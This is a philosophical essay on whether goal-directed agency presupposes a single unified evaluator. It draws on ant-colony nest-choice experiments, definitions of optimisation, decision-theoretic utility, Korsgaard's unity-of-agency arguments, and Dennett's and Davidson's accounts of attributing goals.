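# Does Goal-Directed Agency Require a Single Evaluator, and Can Optimisation Produce One?

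## Optimisation, goals and three meanings of a single evaluator

Goal-directed agency is the capacity of a system to act so that some outcomes come about and others do not. Philosophers, economists and biologists usually explain it by saying that an evaluator ranks the options and the system acts on that ranking. When a person decides where to live, the evaluator seems to be the person. The evaluator is harder to identify in an ant colony, a nervous system, a company or a trained computer program, because each has many parts working at once. On one view, nothing can plan or pursue a goal unless a single evaluator already exists. On a rival view, processes that contain no evaluator, such as natural selection, can produce one, or can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not need one. Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "goal", "evaluator" and "presuppose".

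House-hunting ants show why the definitions matter. When the rock crevice housing a colony of *Temnothorax albipennis* breaks open, scouts look for a new cavity and the colony moves, usually into the better of those available. In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) tested whether this depends on single ants that visit both sites and compare them. They fixed a radio tag half a millimetre square to every worker in six colonies, destroyed each colony's nest and offered it a dark nest, which these ants prefer, and a lighter one. Both had automatic doors that read the tags. In one condition, the doors prevented any ant from seeing both nests until enough scouts had gathered in one to start the move. In the control condition, the doors opened for every tagged ant.

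Preventing ants from comparing the nests made no measurable difference. The median time until the ants began carrying nest-mates was 38 minutes in both conditions, and the three colonies whose new nests were 45 centimetres apart moved into the dark one every time. When the nests were 10 centimetres apart, colonies tended to split between them in both conditions, probably because the doors delayed ants that were following a guide, and many of these then wandered into the wrong nest. Six colonies is a small sample, and single ants of this species can compare nests when they get the chance. But they seldom had the chance here, since only 13 of 115 active ants in the control condition entered both nests.

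Each ant seems to have assessed one nest at a time against its own standard. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, showed in simulations that the colony's choice can be reproduced if each ant accepts a nest that meets its standard and otherwise keeps searching. In the barred condition, no ant could reach the verdict "dark rather than light". Perhaps the colony reached it, or perhaps nothing did and the verdict exists only in an observer's description of where colonies end up.

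### Optimisation without an optimiser

At the very least, the colony optimises. The word suggests that someone is doing the optimising, and Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, set out to define it without that suggestion. Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target states from any point in a larger set of starting states (the "basin of attraction"), and that keeps tending towards the same targets if disturbed on the way.

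One of Flint's examples of optimisation is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If someone changes the guess to 1.8 while the program is running, the next step starts to correct the change, and the program ends on the same answer. Most things do not behave like this. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that is pushed stays in its new orbit. A capped bottle keeps its water in, but it does not optimise either, because a drop placed outside does not go back.

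The definition does not require a system to have one part that optimises and another that is optimised. A robot carrying a vase can be divided this way, but a tree cannot, even though it will regrow after someone cuts it at the trunk. Every cell has a copy of the tree's DNA, and altering a few copies hardly affects its growth, so the DNA is hard to single out as the optimising part. The robot and the tree also differ in what Flint calls retargetability. A programmer can make the robot take the vase to another room by changing a few memory registers, whereas giving the tree a different leaf shape would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once.

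The definition has drawbacks. In the discussion under the essay, the commenter johnswentworth objected that it assumes optimisation happens over time. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve in one step, by algebra, surely optimises, but it has no gradual approach to the answer that anyone could disturb. Flint replied that practical solvers nearly all work by repeated correction, which is a fair point about practice but doesn't answer the counterexample. The definition also counts very simple systems as optimisers. *Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the problem, says that no formal definition is widely accepted yet. It counts simple attractors as optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting class.

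A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom, even if it is nudged on the way. It is an optimising system, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Philosophers following cybernetics had defined goal-directedness by two outward signs: plasticity (the system reaches the end state from different starting points) and persistence (it gets back on course after a disturbance). Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the ball shows both, so it meets their definition. Attempts to amend the definition run into new counterexamples. If it requires at least two independent forces that restore the end state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet under it still qualifies, because gravity and the magnet both pull the bob back to its lowest point.

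Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, concludes that a system's behaviour leaves its goal badly underdetermined. Okasha thinks that if goal-directedness is an objective property at all, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the end state and helps bring it about. On that view, goals can also occur without successful optimisation. For example, a salmon swimming towards a home stream that has dried up still has a goal, even though it has no tendency to reach it.

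A thermostat comes closer to having a goal than the ball does. Its setting represents a temperature, and it compares that with the room's temperature and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. It is less clear whether the thermostat is also an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use four conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether the thermostat meets these conditions depends on the observer's prior choices, such as where to draw the boundary and which goals count as meaningful. On a generous enough reading, even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

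A conventional chess program looks several moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can secure against good replies. Against a weaker opponent, it tends to win by checkmate from a great many positions, whatever the opponent tries. The program optimises, and its goal is written in its code. A programmer could make it play to lose by reversing one sign. It meets the four conditions about as well as any artefact does. Many people would still hesitate to call it an agent in the sense that a human player is one, because the player can throw the game or stop caring about chess.

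### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Decision theory provides the standard vocabulary for ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats a preference as a comparative attitude. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok finds Cardiff more desirable or choice-worthy. Preferences must meet two conditions to form an ordering.

- **Transitivity.** If the traveller likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, then the traveller likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
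- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the traveller likes one at least as much as the other. Someone who cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and does not find them equally good either, has incomplete preferences.

Whether completeness is a demanding condition depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, and on that view completeness always holds, because a person facing two options ends up with one of them. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and a person may have no judgement about two options. Whether rationality requires completeness and transitivity is a separate dispute. The best-known argument in it is that people who violate transitivity expose themselves to sure losses.

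A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers, such as 0 for Amsterdam, 1 for Bangkok and 2 for Cardiff. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 0, 1 and 50 would work equally well. Averaging them therefore makes no sense. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 preserves the order but makes the second gamble look better.

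Numbers that do support averaging come from preferences over gambles. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Bangkok's utility is then

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The sum on the left is the lottery's expected utility, the total of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences over lotteries obey certain axioms, including transitivity and completeness, then some utility function exists such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility (Buchak, *Decision Theory*). Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

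The theorem is not about what goes on in the person's head. Buchak distinguishes "formalism", on which utility is just a convenient way to represent preferences, from "psychological realism", on which it corresponds to something real in the mind, such as strength of desire. People who make claims about a single evaluator often switch from one view to the other without saying so.

### A ranking, a scale and a subject

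The weakest claim is that a system has a *single ranking*, meaning that its choices fit one consistent ordering of outcomes. This describes the pattern of choices and leaves open what produces them. The ant colonies with distant nests showed a single ranking, but the experiment tested this only weakly, because it offered two options and transitivity can be violated only with three or more. The claim can also become empty, because whatever a system does over time, someone can construct a utility function that its choices maximise. It is therefore informative only if the observer has decided in advance what counts as the same outcome.

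A stronger claim is that the system has a *common scale*, a single internal quantity that it uses to compare options and that drives its choice. Neuroscientists call this a common currency. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines it as a single continuous dimension that measures how much better one option is than another, and distinguishes it from both a mere ordering and the utility of economic theory. A common currency is easy to confuse with economic utility. For example, *Representations of Value in the Brain*, an article on the neuroscience of choice, presents a single common scale as mathematically necessary for consistent choice.

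A chooser can rank options consistently without having an internal common scale for comparing them. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) imagine two candidates for a university post. One has an h-index (a measure based on citations) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10; the other has 40 and 7. Suppose the hiring committee always prefers the higher h-index and considers teaching only to break ties. Its choices will be consistent because this rule is complete and transitive, and an economist could write a utility function for any finite list of applicants. But the committee never weighs citations against teaching, so it has a single ranking without a common scale. Walasek and Brown believe that human choice in general lacks a universal scale, while Sripada believes that a common scale operates across much of human psychology.

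The strongest claim is that there is a *single subject*, meaning one agent who makes the evaluation and can own or revise it. The chess program has a common scale, since it gives every position a number and uses the numbers to choose its move. But it has no standpoint from which to conclude that it overrates bishops and should stop, so the programmer has to do that. Okasha similarly distinguishes whole persons from their parts. The cerebral cortex processes visual information, but it is the person who sees the approaching car. If a brain region turns out to carry a value signal for every option, that is likewise a fact about a part of the person, and it leaves open whose evaluation the signal expresses.

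Each of the three claims needs its own evidence, because a bolder claim need not imply the one before it. On Sripada's account, irrelevant features of the situation can shift an option's place on the common scale, so a system may have a common scale and still choose inconsistently. And the person who cannot rank literacy against long life is still one person.

### What "presupposes" can mean

The claim that agency presupposes a single evaluator can be conceptual or causal. The conceptual claim is that we would not call anything an agent unless it had a single evaluator. On this reading, the evaluator need not exist before the agent does, just as nobody has to be a spouse before the wedding that creates the marriage. The causal claim is that a single evaluator must exist before planning can start, as fuel must be present before a fire can start. Reflection on what we mean by "agent" might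 establish the conceptual claim, but it cannot establish the causal one, which depends on how agents actually come about.

Okasha's account of organisms shows how someone can accept the conceptual claim but reject the causal one. Biologists can sensibly describe an organism as an agent with a goal only if its traits mostly serve one end, a condition Okasha calls unity of purpose. But that unity is itself a product of evolution, which gave organisms mechanisms that suppress conflict among their genes and cells. Okasha therefore describes the link between internal conflict and the loss of integrity as an empirical principle with a "conceptual counterpart". Sripada, by contrast, treats the common scale as a purely empirical hypothesis, which would be false in any domain where choices turned out to depend on fixed condition-action rules or on rank order alone.

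An agent can also be unified at each moment without being unified over time. Someone might prefer every evening to get up at six the next day, and prefer every morning to sleep in. Their preferences at each moment may be complete and transitive, but no single ranking covers the whole day. The ants are nearly the reverse case. During a move, scouts go in and out of both nests and the colony is clearly divided, but the three colonies with distant nests settled on the dark one in both of their trials, a week apart. A plan needs something to stay the same from one day to the next, and an argument that an agent must be unified when it acts does not settle whether anything must.

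## The argument that action requires a unified agent

The best-known argument that an agent must be unified when it acts comes from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. It began as a reply to Derek Parfit, who held that a person is nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. If Parfit is right, no deep fact makes someone the same person from one year to the next, and perhaps none makes them one person now. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard accepts this for the sake of argument, but holds that someone who is reading, feeling thirsty and tapping a foot all at once is still one person because they have to act. Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) makes the bolder claim that a movement counts as an action only if a unified agent produces it.

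### One body, many motives

The 1989 argument has five steps.

1. A person has many motives at once, and some of them call for incompatible movements.
2. The person has only one body to act with, so while the conflict lasts, the conflicting motives achieve nothing.
3. To act, the person must therefore settle the conflict somehow.
4. Someone who settles it by deliberating cannot simply wait to see which desire wins. They have to choose for reasons, as if they were something over and above their desires.
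5. Choosing for reasons means identifying with some principle or way of choosing, and this identification makes the chooser one agent.

Korsgaard uses split-brain patients to illustrate the need to settle conflicts. Surgeons have cut these patients' corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that connects the two halves of the brain. In certain experiments, the two hemispheres work separately and seem unaware of each other's activities. Korsgaard compares them to a married couple, who share a home and ideally communicate. If the hemispheres disagree and each sends its own orders to the limbs, the two sides of the body will try to do different things. Something like this happened to a patient who went to hug his wife with one arm and shoved her off with the other. Korsgaard argues that neither hemisphere can get anything done unless they come to an agreement.

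But these patients also show that it can take little to end a conflict. Korsgaard relies on a 1971 paper by Thomas Nagel, according to which the patients seem normal in everyday life and show signs of division only under experimental conditions. The hemispheres apparently coordinate by other routes. If the left one turns the neck to look at something, the right one feels the tug and looks too. Korsgaard uses this example to show that coordination requires communication but not a common subject of experience. It also suggests that coordination does not require anyone to weigh reasons, since the right hemisphere responds to the tug and not to a reason for looking.

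Having one body is also a looser constraint than it seems. People can walk, talk and worry at the same time, so motives have to compete only when they need the same limbs in different places, and even then they can take turns. Two hemispheres that controlled the body on alternate days would never block each other, even if they agreed on nothing except perhaps the schedule.

### Does a conflict need a judge?

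The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that acts on its desires of the moment and doesn't care which of them moves it. A wanton that is both hungry and sleepy will eat if its hunger is stronger. It has many motives and one body, and it always manages to act, but it never judges that eating is the better option. Similarly, the ant colonies that chose between two nests settled on one even when no ant could compare the two. So a conflict between options has to be resolved before the creature or colony can act, but a process without an evaluator can resolve it.

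Such a process need not even produce a single ranking. Suppose the wanton chooses eating over sleeping and sleeping over playing, but playing over eating, because the sight of a playmate dulls its hunger. It does one definite thing on each occasion, but its choices form a cycle, so they fit no consistent ordering of the three activities.

Korsgaard anticipates this objection and concedes that when people choose, their strongest desire may well win. But they cannot think of it that way while they are deliberating. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city does not settle the matter by predicting which of their desires will be stronger. They might count the strength of a desire as a reason to act on it, but then they have adopted a principle about strong desires, which is different from being caused to act by one.

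This is the most convincing part of the argument, but it applies only to creatures that deliberate, and it is a claim about how they must regard themselves. Korsgaard follows Kant in distinguishing two standpoints. We explain and predict what people do from the theoretical standpoint, and we decide what to do from the practical one. The unified chooser belongs to the practical standpoint, and Korsgaard denies that an outside observer should expect to find a separate entity corresponding to it.

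A critic might reply that the unified chooser is then an illusion, though perhaps a useful one. This reply comes naturally to anyone who accepts what Korsgaard (2014), in *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, calls the naturalistic conception, on which someone is an agent when certain of their mental states cause their movements. Korsgaard answers that calling the chooser an illusion assumes that the theoretical standpoint settles the question, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about. That seems a fair defence of the conceptual claim that we cannot deliberate without thinking of ourselves as a single agent. It does not support the causal claim that a single evaluator has to exist before planning can start, because causal claims belong to the theoretical standpoint.

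### Actions that belong to the whole agent

Korsgaard's argument in *Self-Constitution* starts from the difference between what a person does and what merely happens in them. Garnett (2011) explains this difference with a political example in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, the pundit speaks only as a private individual. If the foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada makes it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister that role. Korsgaard thinks that people's actions belong to them in a similar way.

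1. An action differs from a mere event because it belongs to an agent.
2. If a force at work inside a person produces a movement, the movement belongs to that force and not to the person.
3. An action must therefore come from the person as a whole.
4. A person with many motives can act as a whole only if something like a constitution gives each part of them a role. Inclinations supply proposals, and reason decides whether to act on them.
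5. Without a constitution of this kind, there are movements but no actions.

Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, calls this the Constitutional Model and contrasts it with Hume's "Combat Model", in which reason and passion are separate forces competing for control. In the Constitutional Model, reason decides but isn't supposed to be a dictator. Korsgaard argues, in a passage of the book reposted by the forum user NonZeroSum as *Kant and the Constitutional Model (Christine Korsgaard)*, that a person identifies with their whole constitution, and with reason only because the constitution gives it the job of ruling. A people under a republican constitution is similarly unified by its procedures, without a central authority. So Korsgaard's agent is a single subject, but under this model it doesn't have to compare its options on a common scale.

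Much ordinary behaviour does not fit the claim that a movement belongs either to the whole person or to a force inside them. In *Body as the Unity of Action*, Thompson recalls cycling slowly while recovering from severe back pain when a boy stuck a stick into the front wheel and said he thought it was funny. Thompson slapped him before deliberating, and it felt as if the hand had acted alone. Thompson thinks the slap was not an action by Korsgaard's standards, because nothing in Thompson's peaceable constitution authorised it. Yet, unlike falling off the bicycle, the slap was aimed at the boy and responded to his provocation.

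Drawing on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Thompson proposes that the body does most of the unifying. A cyclist coordinates steering, pedalling and posture in a single activity, and is likely to fall off if they start thinking about the principles of balance.

Animals pose a related problem. An antelope acts when it runs from a lion, but not when it falls off a cliff. Korsgaard agrees that animals act, and admits that this is hard to reconcile with the view that Kantian principles are part of what makes anything an action. Korsgaard answers that an animal acts when its movement comes from its "form", the organisation that makes it the kind of animal it is. Thompson objects that this changes the meaning of "constitution". The constitution of water is H₂O, while the constitution of a state is a set of rules that people adopt. The objection seems right, and it matters because an antelope's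 organisation does not include anyone who considers proposals. If that organisation is enough for action, then action in general requires a coordinated body, and reason's deciding role is specific to people.

### Acting without a general principle

Korsgaard also argues that people, at least, need general principles in order to act. She argues against "particularistic willing", which means acting on a desire this once, without treating it as an instance of any rule. Suppose someone wants to do two incompatible things. If they have a principle that favours one, and regard that principle as expressing who they are, they can regard the choice as their own. A particularistic willer has no such principle, so they can identify only with each desire as it arises. Korsgaard concludes that they are a "mere heap" of impulses and not an agent.

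Garnett objects that people can also identify with a desire about their desires. Someone who wants to be moved by their ambition, and feels that this wish expresses who they are, is no more a spectator of their own choices than someone who has a principle. Korsgaard might answer that the person could always step back from the wish and see it as one more force acting on them. But they could step back from a principle too, and would then need a higher principle to decide whether to keep it, and so on without end. Korsgaard says elsewhere that the regress stops at principles that are part of what it is to reason and act. Garnett replies that she can't rely on such principles here, because the argument is supposed to prove that they exist. In practice, people stop reflecting when they have to get on with things, and act on whatever they identify with at the time.

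Garnett's best case comes from Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she finds that she cannot do it and keeps the child. She has not changed her mind about the reasons. She acts on her desire to keep this child, and she wants to be moved by that desire. She cares very much about which desire moves her, so she is not a wanton. She isn't applying a rule about what mothers should do, or even about what she should do with a future child, yet it would be strange to say that nobody acted.

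Korsgaard tries to rule out such cases in a footnote, arguing that a particularistic willer who says "I am the one who acts on that desire" can only mean "the desire I am acting on now", which makes the thought empty. Garnett answers that someone can recognise a thing as one of a type and still want only that thing. For example, a child can know that his blanket is a blanket and still accept no other, even one exactly like it. This answer succeeds, so Korsgaard's argument shows only that a reflective agent has to identify with something, and a single, particular attachment can be enough.

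### Agents smaller and larger than a person

Something other than a human being might also do the identifying. Korsgaard accepts that agents come in different sizes, including states and corporations, but maintains that the human body is the basic kind of agent, at least with present technology. The philosopher Carol Rovane, who shares much of Korsgaard's approach, disagrees. She holds that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity, meaning a commitment to resolve contradictions among a set of beliefs, accept what follows from them, rank options transitively, and judge what would be best given everything in the set. The set may include all of one person's thoughts, some of them, or thoughts that belong to several people.

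On Rovane's account, projects determine the boundaries of an agent. Her example is a philosophy department that has to design a PhD curriculum. If its members simply vote, a student who asks why a course is compulsory can only learn that the vote went that way. If they instead pool every relevant consideration and work out what follows, the department can give a reason, which may not match any one professor's reasoning. The thoughts a professor contributes then become part of the department's point of view. The professor's other thoughts, about family or research, belong to an agent somewhat smaller than a human being. Rovane calls this division rational fragmentation and doesn't regard it as a failing.

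Rovane also rejects the argument from having one body. Even under the artificial conditions of the experiments, split-brain patients work to coordinate what they see with what they do, but they do so automatically, without considering whether it is worth the trouble. Animals that cannot deliberate have the same kind of coordination. One body therefore guarantees some coordination of movement, but not a single point of view from which to deliberate, even at a single moment. This seems correct, but it leaves open how agents that share a body should settle conflicts over its use. Suppose the department has a claim on the professor's Thursday evening for a curriculum meeting, and the smaller agent has a claim on it for a daughter's concert. The professor's body cannot be at both, so something has to decide between them, and it is unclear why the decision should belong to either agent.

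It is also unclear who makes the commitment to unity. If an agent has to make it, the agent already exists and the commitment cannot be what creates it. Rovane answers that the commitment is a feature of the thoughts themselves. It consists in the way they take account of one another as bearing on the same project, and it requires nothing beyond them. Before the agent exists, there is a human being with a body, a brain, a centre of consciousness and the capacity to take on commitments. Rovane thinks that everyone starts life as a wanton and takes on small projects before large ones. For instance, a child who wants to finish a jigsaw has to coordinate a few thoughts and actions for ten minutes, long before having any view about how to live.

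On this account, the commitment and the agent come into existence together. Rovane describes what an agent consists of but says much less about what produces one. One thought might "take account of" another because some mechanism links them, but Rovane refuses to reduce commitments to causal dispositions, arguing that people can be committed to things they never get round to doing. Alternatively, somebody might link the thoughts, but then an agent would have to exist before the commitment.

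One of Korsgaard's political examples suggests how unity could begin without anyone having the authority to create it. In the passage that NonZeroSum reposted, a hundred people want to form a state. Ninety-eight want democracy, and two want to be ruled by a man called Solomon. They cannot settle this by voting, because they disagree about whether the majority should rule. Korsgaard leaves this unresolved and, following Kant, supposes that a ruler has somehow emerged, not necessarily legitimately, and has set up a republican constitution. From then on the people govern themselves, and the dubious beginning no longer matters. Korsgaard uses the example to argue that reason should not rule a person as a despot. But if states and persons are as alike as Korsgaard says, a person's constitution could also begin in a process that no unified agent authorised.

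### Fragmented agents and degrees of unity

People whose unity has broken down are an obvious test of whether action requires unity. Kennett and Matthews (2002), in *Identity, control and responsibility*, describe dissociative identity disorder as a condition in which a person appears to have more than one personality, and sometimes very many. In *The Unity and disunity of agency*, Kennett and Matthews (2003) use dissociation to examine what they call the unity of agency thesis, the Kantian view that effective agency requires unity of purpose both at a time and over time. They point out that much of what makes a life valuable depends on long-lasting roles, such as being a parent, a teacher or an engineer. To fill such a role, people must be able to think of themselves as engaged in it and subject to its demands. Dissociation can disrupt this. For example, someone may promise on Monday to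 collect a child from school on Friday, but by Friday it may seem to them that somebody else made the promise.

Kennett and Matthews conclude that unity is something people rationally strive for, and that psychiatric treatment in such cases should aim to restore effective agency. This is a good argument that fragmentation is bad for people. It isn't an argument that fragmented people do not act. Some of them have stood trial, and as Kennett and Matthews report in the earlier article, some of the trials ended in verdicts of not guilty. Lawyers and philosophers would hardly argue about whether these defendants were responsible if the defendants had merely moved, like someone falling downstairs. (Elijah Millgram suspects that unity looks compulsory to philosophers partly because they always contrast it with fragmentation.)

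A defender of the requirement could say that each personality is a small unified agent. That would fit Rovane's view, but it makes the requirement hard to test, because whenever an agent turns out to be divided, the defender can redraw its boundary around an undivided part. Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, treats disorders of agency as real cases of agency. Berdini concludes from these cases, and from cases in which other people distort or displace someone's agency, that Korsgaard's norms seem neither necessary nor sufficient for agency, and that a theory of agency has to allow for degrees.

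Korsgaard's own theory already allows for degrees of unity, to explain how irrational action is possible. People often act irrationally, but if rational principles are part of what makes something an action, irrational action looks impossible. Korsgaard responds by comparing actions to houses. A house is meant to give shelter. One with a leaking roof does this badly, but it is still a house, and it stops being one only when it fails altogether. Likewise, a defective action is still an action. People achieve unity by acting, and they can be more or less unified.

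Garnett finds this reply promising but thinks it changes the subject. In the argument against particularistic willing, a person either has a principle of choice or is a heap, with nothing in between. How well a principle unifies a person comes in degrees, but having one does not obviously do so, and Korsgaard has not shown that action requires this richer kind of unity. It might simply be a good quality in an agent, like being clever or agile. Republican constitutions deliberately separate the branches of government, and nobody thinks this makes them defective.

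The richer kind of unity is also hard to measure. Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam but goes for a walk to clear his head. He enters a shop for a book he sees in the window, but before he finds it he meets a friend and goes with him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without the book or a beer, in too much pain to study. Korsgaard regards Jeremy as badly disunified because each impulse undercuts the one before. Garnett points out that Jeremy has followed one principle all evening, acting on his strongest desire. Korsgaard considers a tyrant who single-mindedly pursues power even less unified than Jeremy, though the tyrant's choices may fit a single ranking very well.

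Jeremy differs from a wanton only in treating the strength of a desire as a reason to act on it. The two could behave identically for a whole evening, so any extra unity Jeremy has lies in how he regards his choices. This kind of unity cannot be what makes goal-directed behaviour possible, because the wanton can behave the same way without it.

Once we accept that unity comes in degrees, the claim that action requires a unified agent becomes much weaker. If people unify themselves by acting, some of their actions must come from agents who are not yet very unified, so acting cannot require a high degree of unity. It still requires some minimum of organisation, but a wanton or an antelope has enough to get food or run from a lion. The comparison with houses also fails here, because a house has a builder who exists before it does. Garnett describes the raw material of a Korsgaardian agent as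 a "proto-agent", a heap of desires that is not yet an agent. Something has to start turning the heap into an agent, and Korsgaard does not try to say what it is. She wrote in 1989 that if the question of what makes it possible to integrate a person's mental functions is a causal one, it is for neurologists to answer.

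## What is assumed when a system is said to have goals

Korsgaard's argument is about how agents have to regard themselves when they decide, but people who observe an agent can also assume that it is unified. Observers explain much behaviour by citing goals, as when someone says that a mouse turned left because it wanted the cheese. If such explanations work only for creatures whose goals fit together, anyone who gives one assumes some unity in the creature without looking inside it. How much unity they assume depends on what a goal is, and functionalism is a common starting point for answering that question.

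### Defining a state by what it does

Functionalism is the doctrine that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately crude account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing. In human beings, the firing of certain nerve fibres may play this role. If a silicon-based state played the same role in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

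Behaviourists tried to define mental states by behaviour alone. This failed because no mental state produces any particular behaviour by itself. Someone who believes it is about to rain won't take an umbrella if they enjoy getting wet. Functionalists therefore define mental states together, by their relations to stimuli, behaviour and one another. Blanca's desire for coffee, for example, is a state that leads her to order it when someone offers, unless she has a stronger desire to avoid it.

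This definition assumes that desires differ in strength and that the stronger one prevails. It does not require anything in Blanca to compare them, and Frankfurt's wanton could satisfy it. So functionalism does not by itself presuppose an evaluator. Whether it presupposes coherent goals depends on whether we identify a goal as whatever makes the best sense of a system's behaviour or as a representation inside the system that the system uses in choosing.

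### Goals as the best interpretation of behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the first approach and calls it the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player can predict in this way that a computer will not capture a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so, without knowing how the program or the circuits work. Dennett holds that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions really does have beliefs and desires.

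Dennett's intentional stance seems to apply too easily. Someone could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that we knew this already, so the stance adds nothing. But then a system's goals might seem to depend on how much the observer knows. Dennett therefore imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A human who overhears a woman's half of a telephone call predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian can predict the same thing, but only by calculating the path of the car and of everything it might collide with. If the Martians never think of people as having beliefs and desires, they miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone uses it. Whether the stance succeeds is an objective matter, even though observers are free to adopt it or not.

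*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that citing a goal is worthwhile when it groups behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal may seek food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical process occurs in all and only those cases. A thermostat does poorly on this test because one mechanism explains everything it does. The test concerns the different ways of pursuing one goal, so a creature could pass it and still have several conflicting goals.

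Dennett's recipe also assumes that a system's goals and beliefs cohere. The observer starts by supposing that the system is perfectly rational, with no contradictory beliefs, and relaxes this assumption only as far as the system's behaviour requires. If people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have.

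In *Mental Events*, Davidson argues that interpreting a person requires assuming that they are largely coherent. He compares this assumption to the rule that "longer than" is transitive, without which nobody could assign lengths to rods or even put them in order. Someone who seems to find three rods that break the rule could give it up, but they would then have no use for the concept of length. They could instead blame the test or decide that the rods are not rigid. Similarly, an observer cannot credit a person with beliefs and desires one at a time, because the content of each depends on its place among the others. The observer has to find a largely consistent pattern before they can judge that the person has made a mistake.

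The encyclopedia lists Dennett and Davidson among functionalism's critics because they hold that beliefs and desires must make sense of behaviour, not just cause it. But like functionalists, they don't think it matters what a goal is made of.

The consistent pattern can cover only part of a person. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson describes a man who throws a fallen branch off a park path into a hedge, then realises on the tram home that it may stick out and hurt someone. He judges that, all things considered, going back is not worth the time and trouble, but he goes back anyway. His wish to move the branch explains why he goes back. The wish makes him ignore his principle of doing what he judges best, although it is no argument against that principle.

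There is nothing odd about one person's mental state causing another person's without being a reason for it. Someone may grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into the garden, and the neighbour, unaware of the plan, comes because they want to see the flower. Davidson concludes that a single mind must also have partly independent divisions, each more consistent than the whole. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses a simpler explanation by the philosopher John Heil, that a desire can have more power to move someone than its place in their ranking would suggest. This seems enough to explain the man in the park, who knows what he is doing.

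Davidson does require something like a single evaluator for judging what is best all things considered, because the person must have the competing considerations together in one division of the mind. But this applies only to creatures that make such judgements, and a mouse may never make one. To attribute goals in general, an interpreter needs only something close to a single ranking over at least part of what the system does. The interpreter need not find a common scale or a single subject, because the intentional stance does not depend on what produces the behaviour. Dennett applies it even to clams, and it would work for an ant colony that moves into the darker of two nests.

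### Goals as representations inside the system

Dennett separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, which he considers beyond doubt, is that talk of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that a roughly matching pattern of states in the brain produces that behaviour. He expects some version of the second claim to prove correct, but thinks it needs its own evidence.

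Realists about representation build on the second claim, treating a goal as an internal state that represents an outcome and helps to determine what the system does. On this account, a system's goals need not be coherent. A person could have one state that represents being well fed and guides them towards food, and another that represents being thin and guides them away from it. Both would be real goals despite the conflict. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists usually leave coherence out of their accounts of agency and should include it.

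Shea distinguishes outcome-directed systems, whose behaviour tends to bring about certain outcomes whatever goes on inside them, from goal-directed systems, which pursue outcomes by computing with real internal representations. An account based on outcomes automatically includes some coherence, since a system that keeps undoing its own work doesn't reliably bring anything about. Coherence isn't automatic in an account based on internal representations, because each representation can function correctly while the results conflict.

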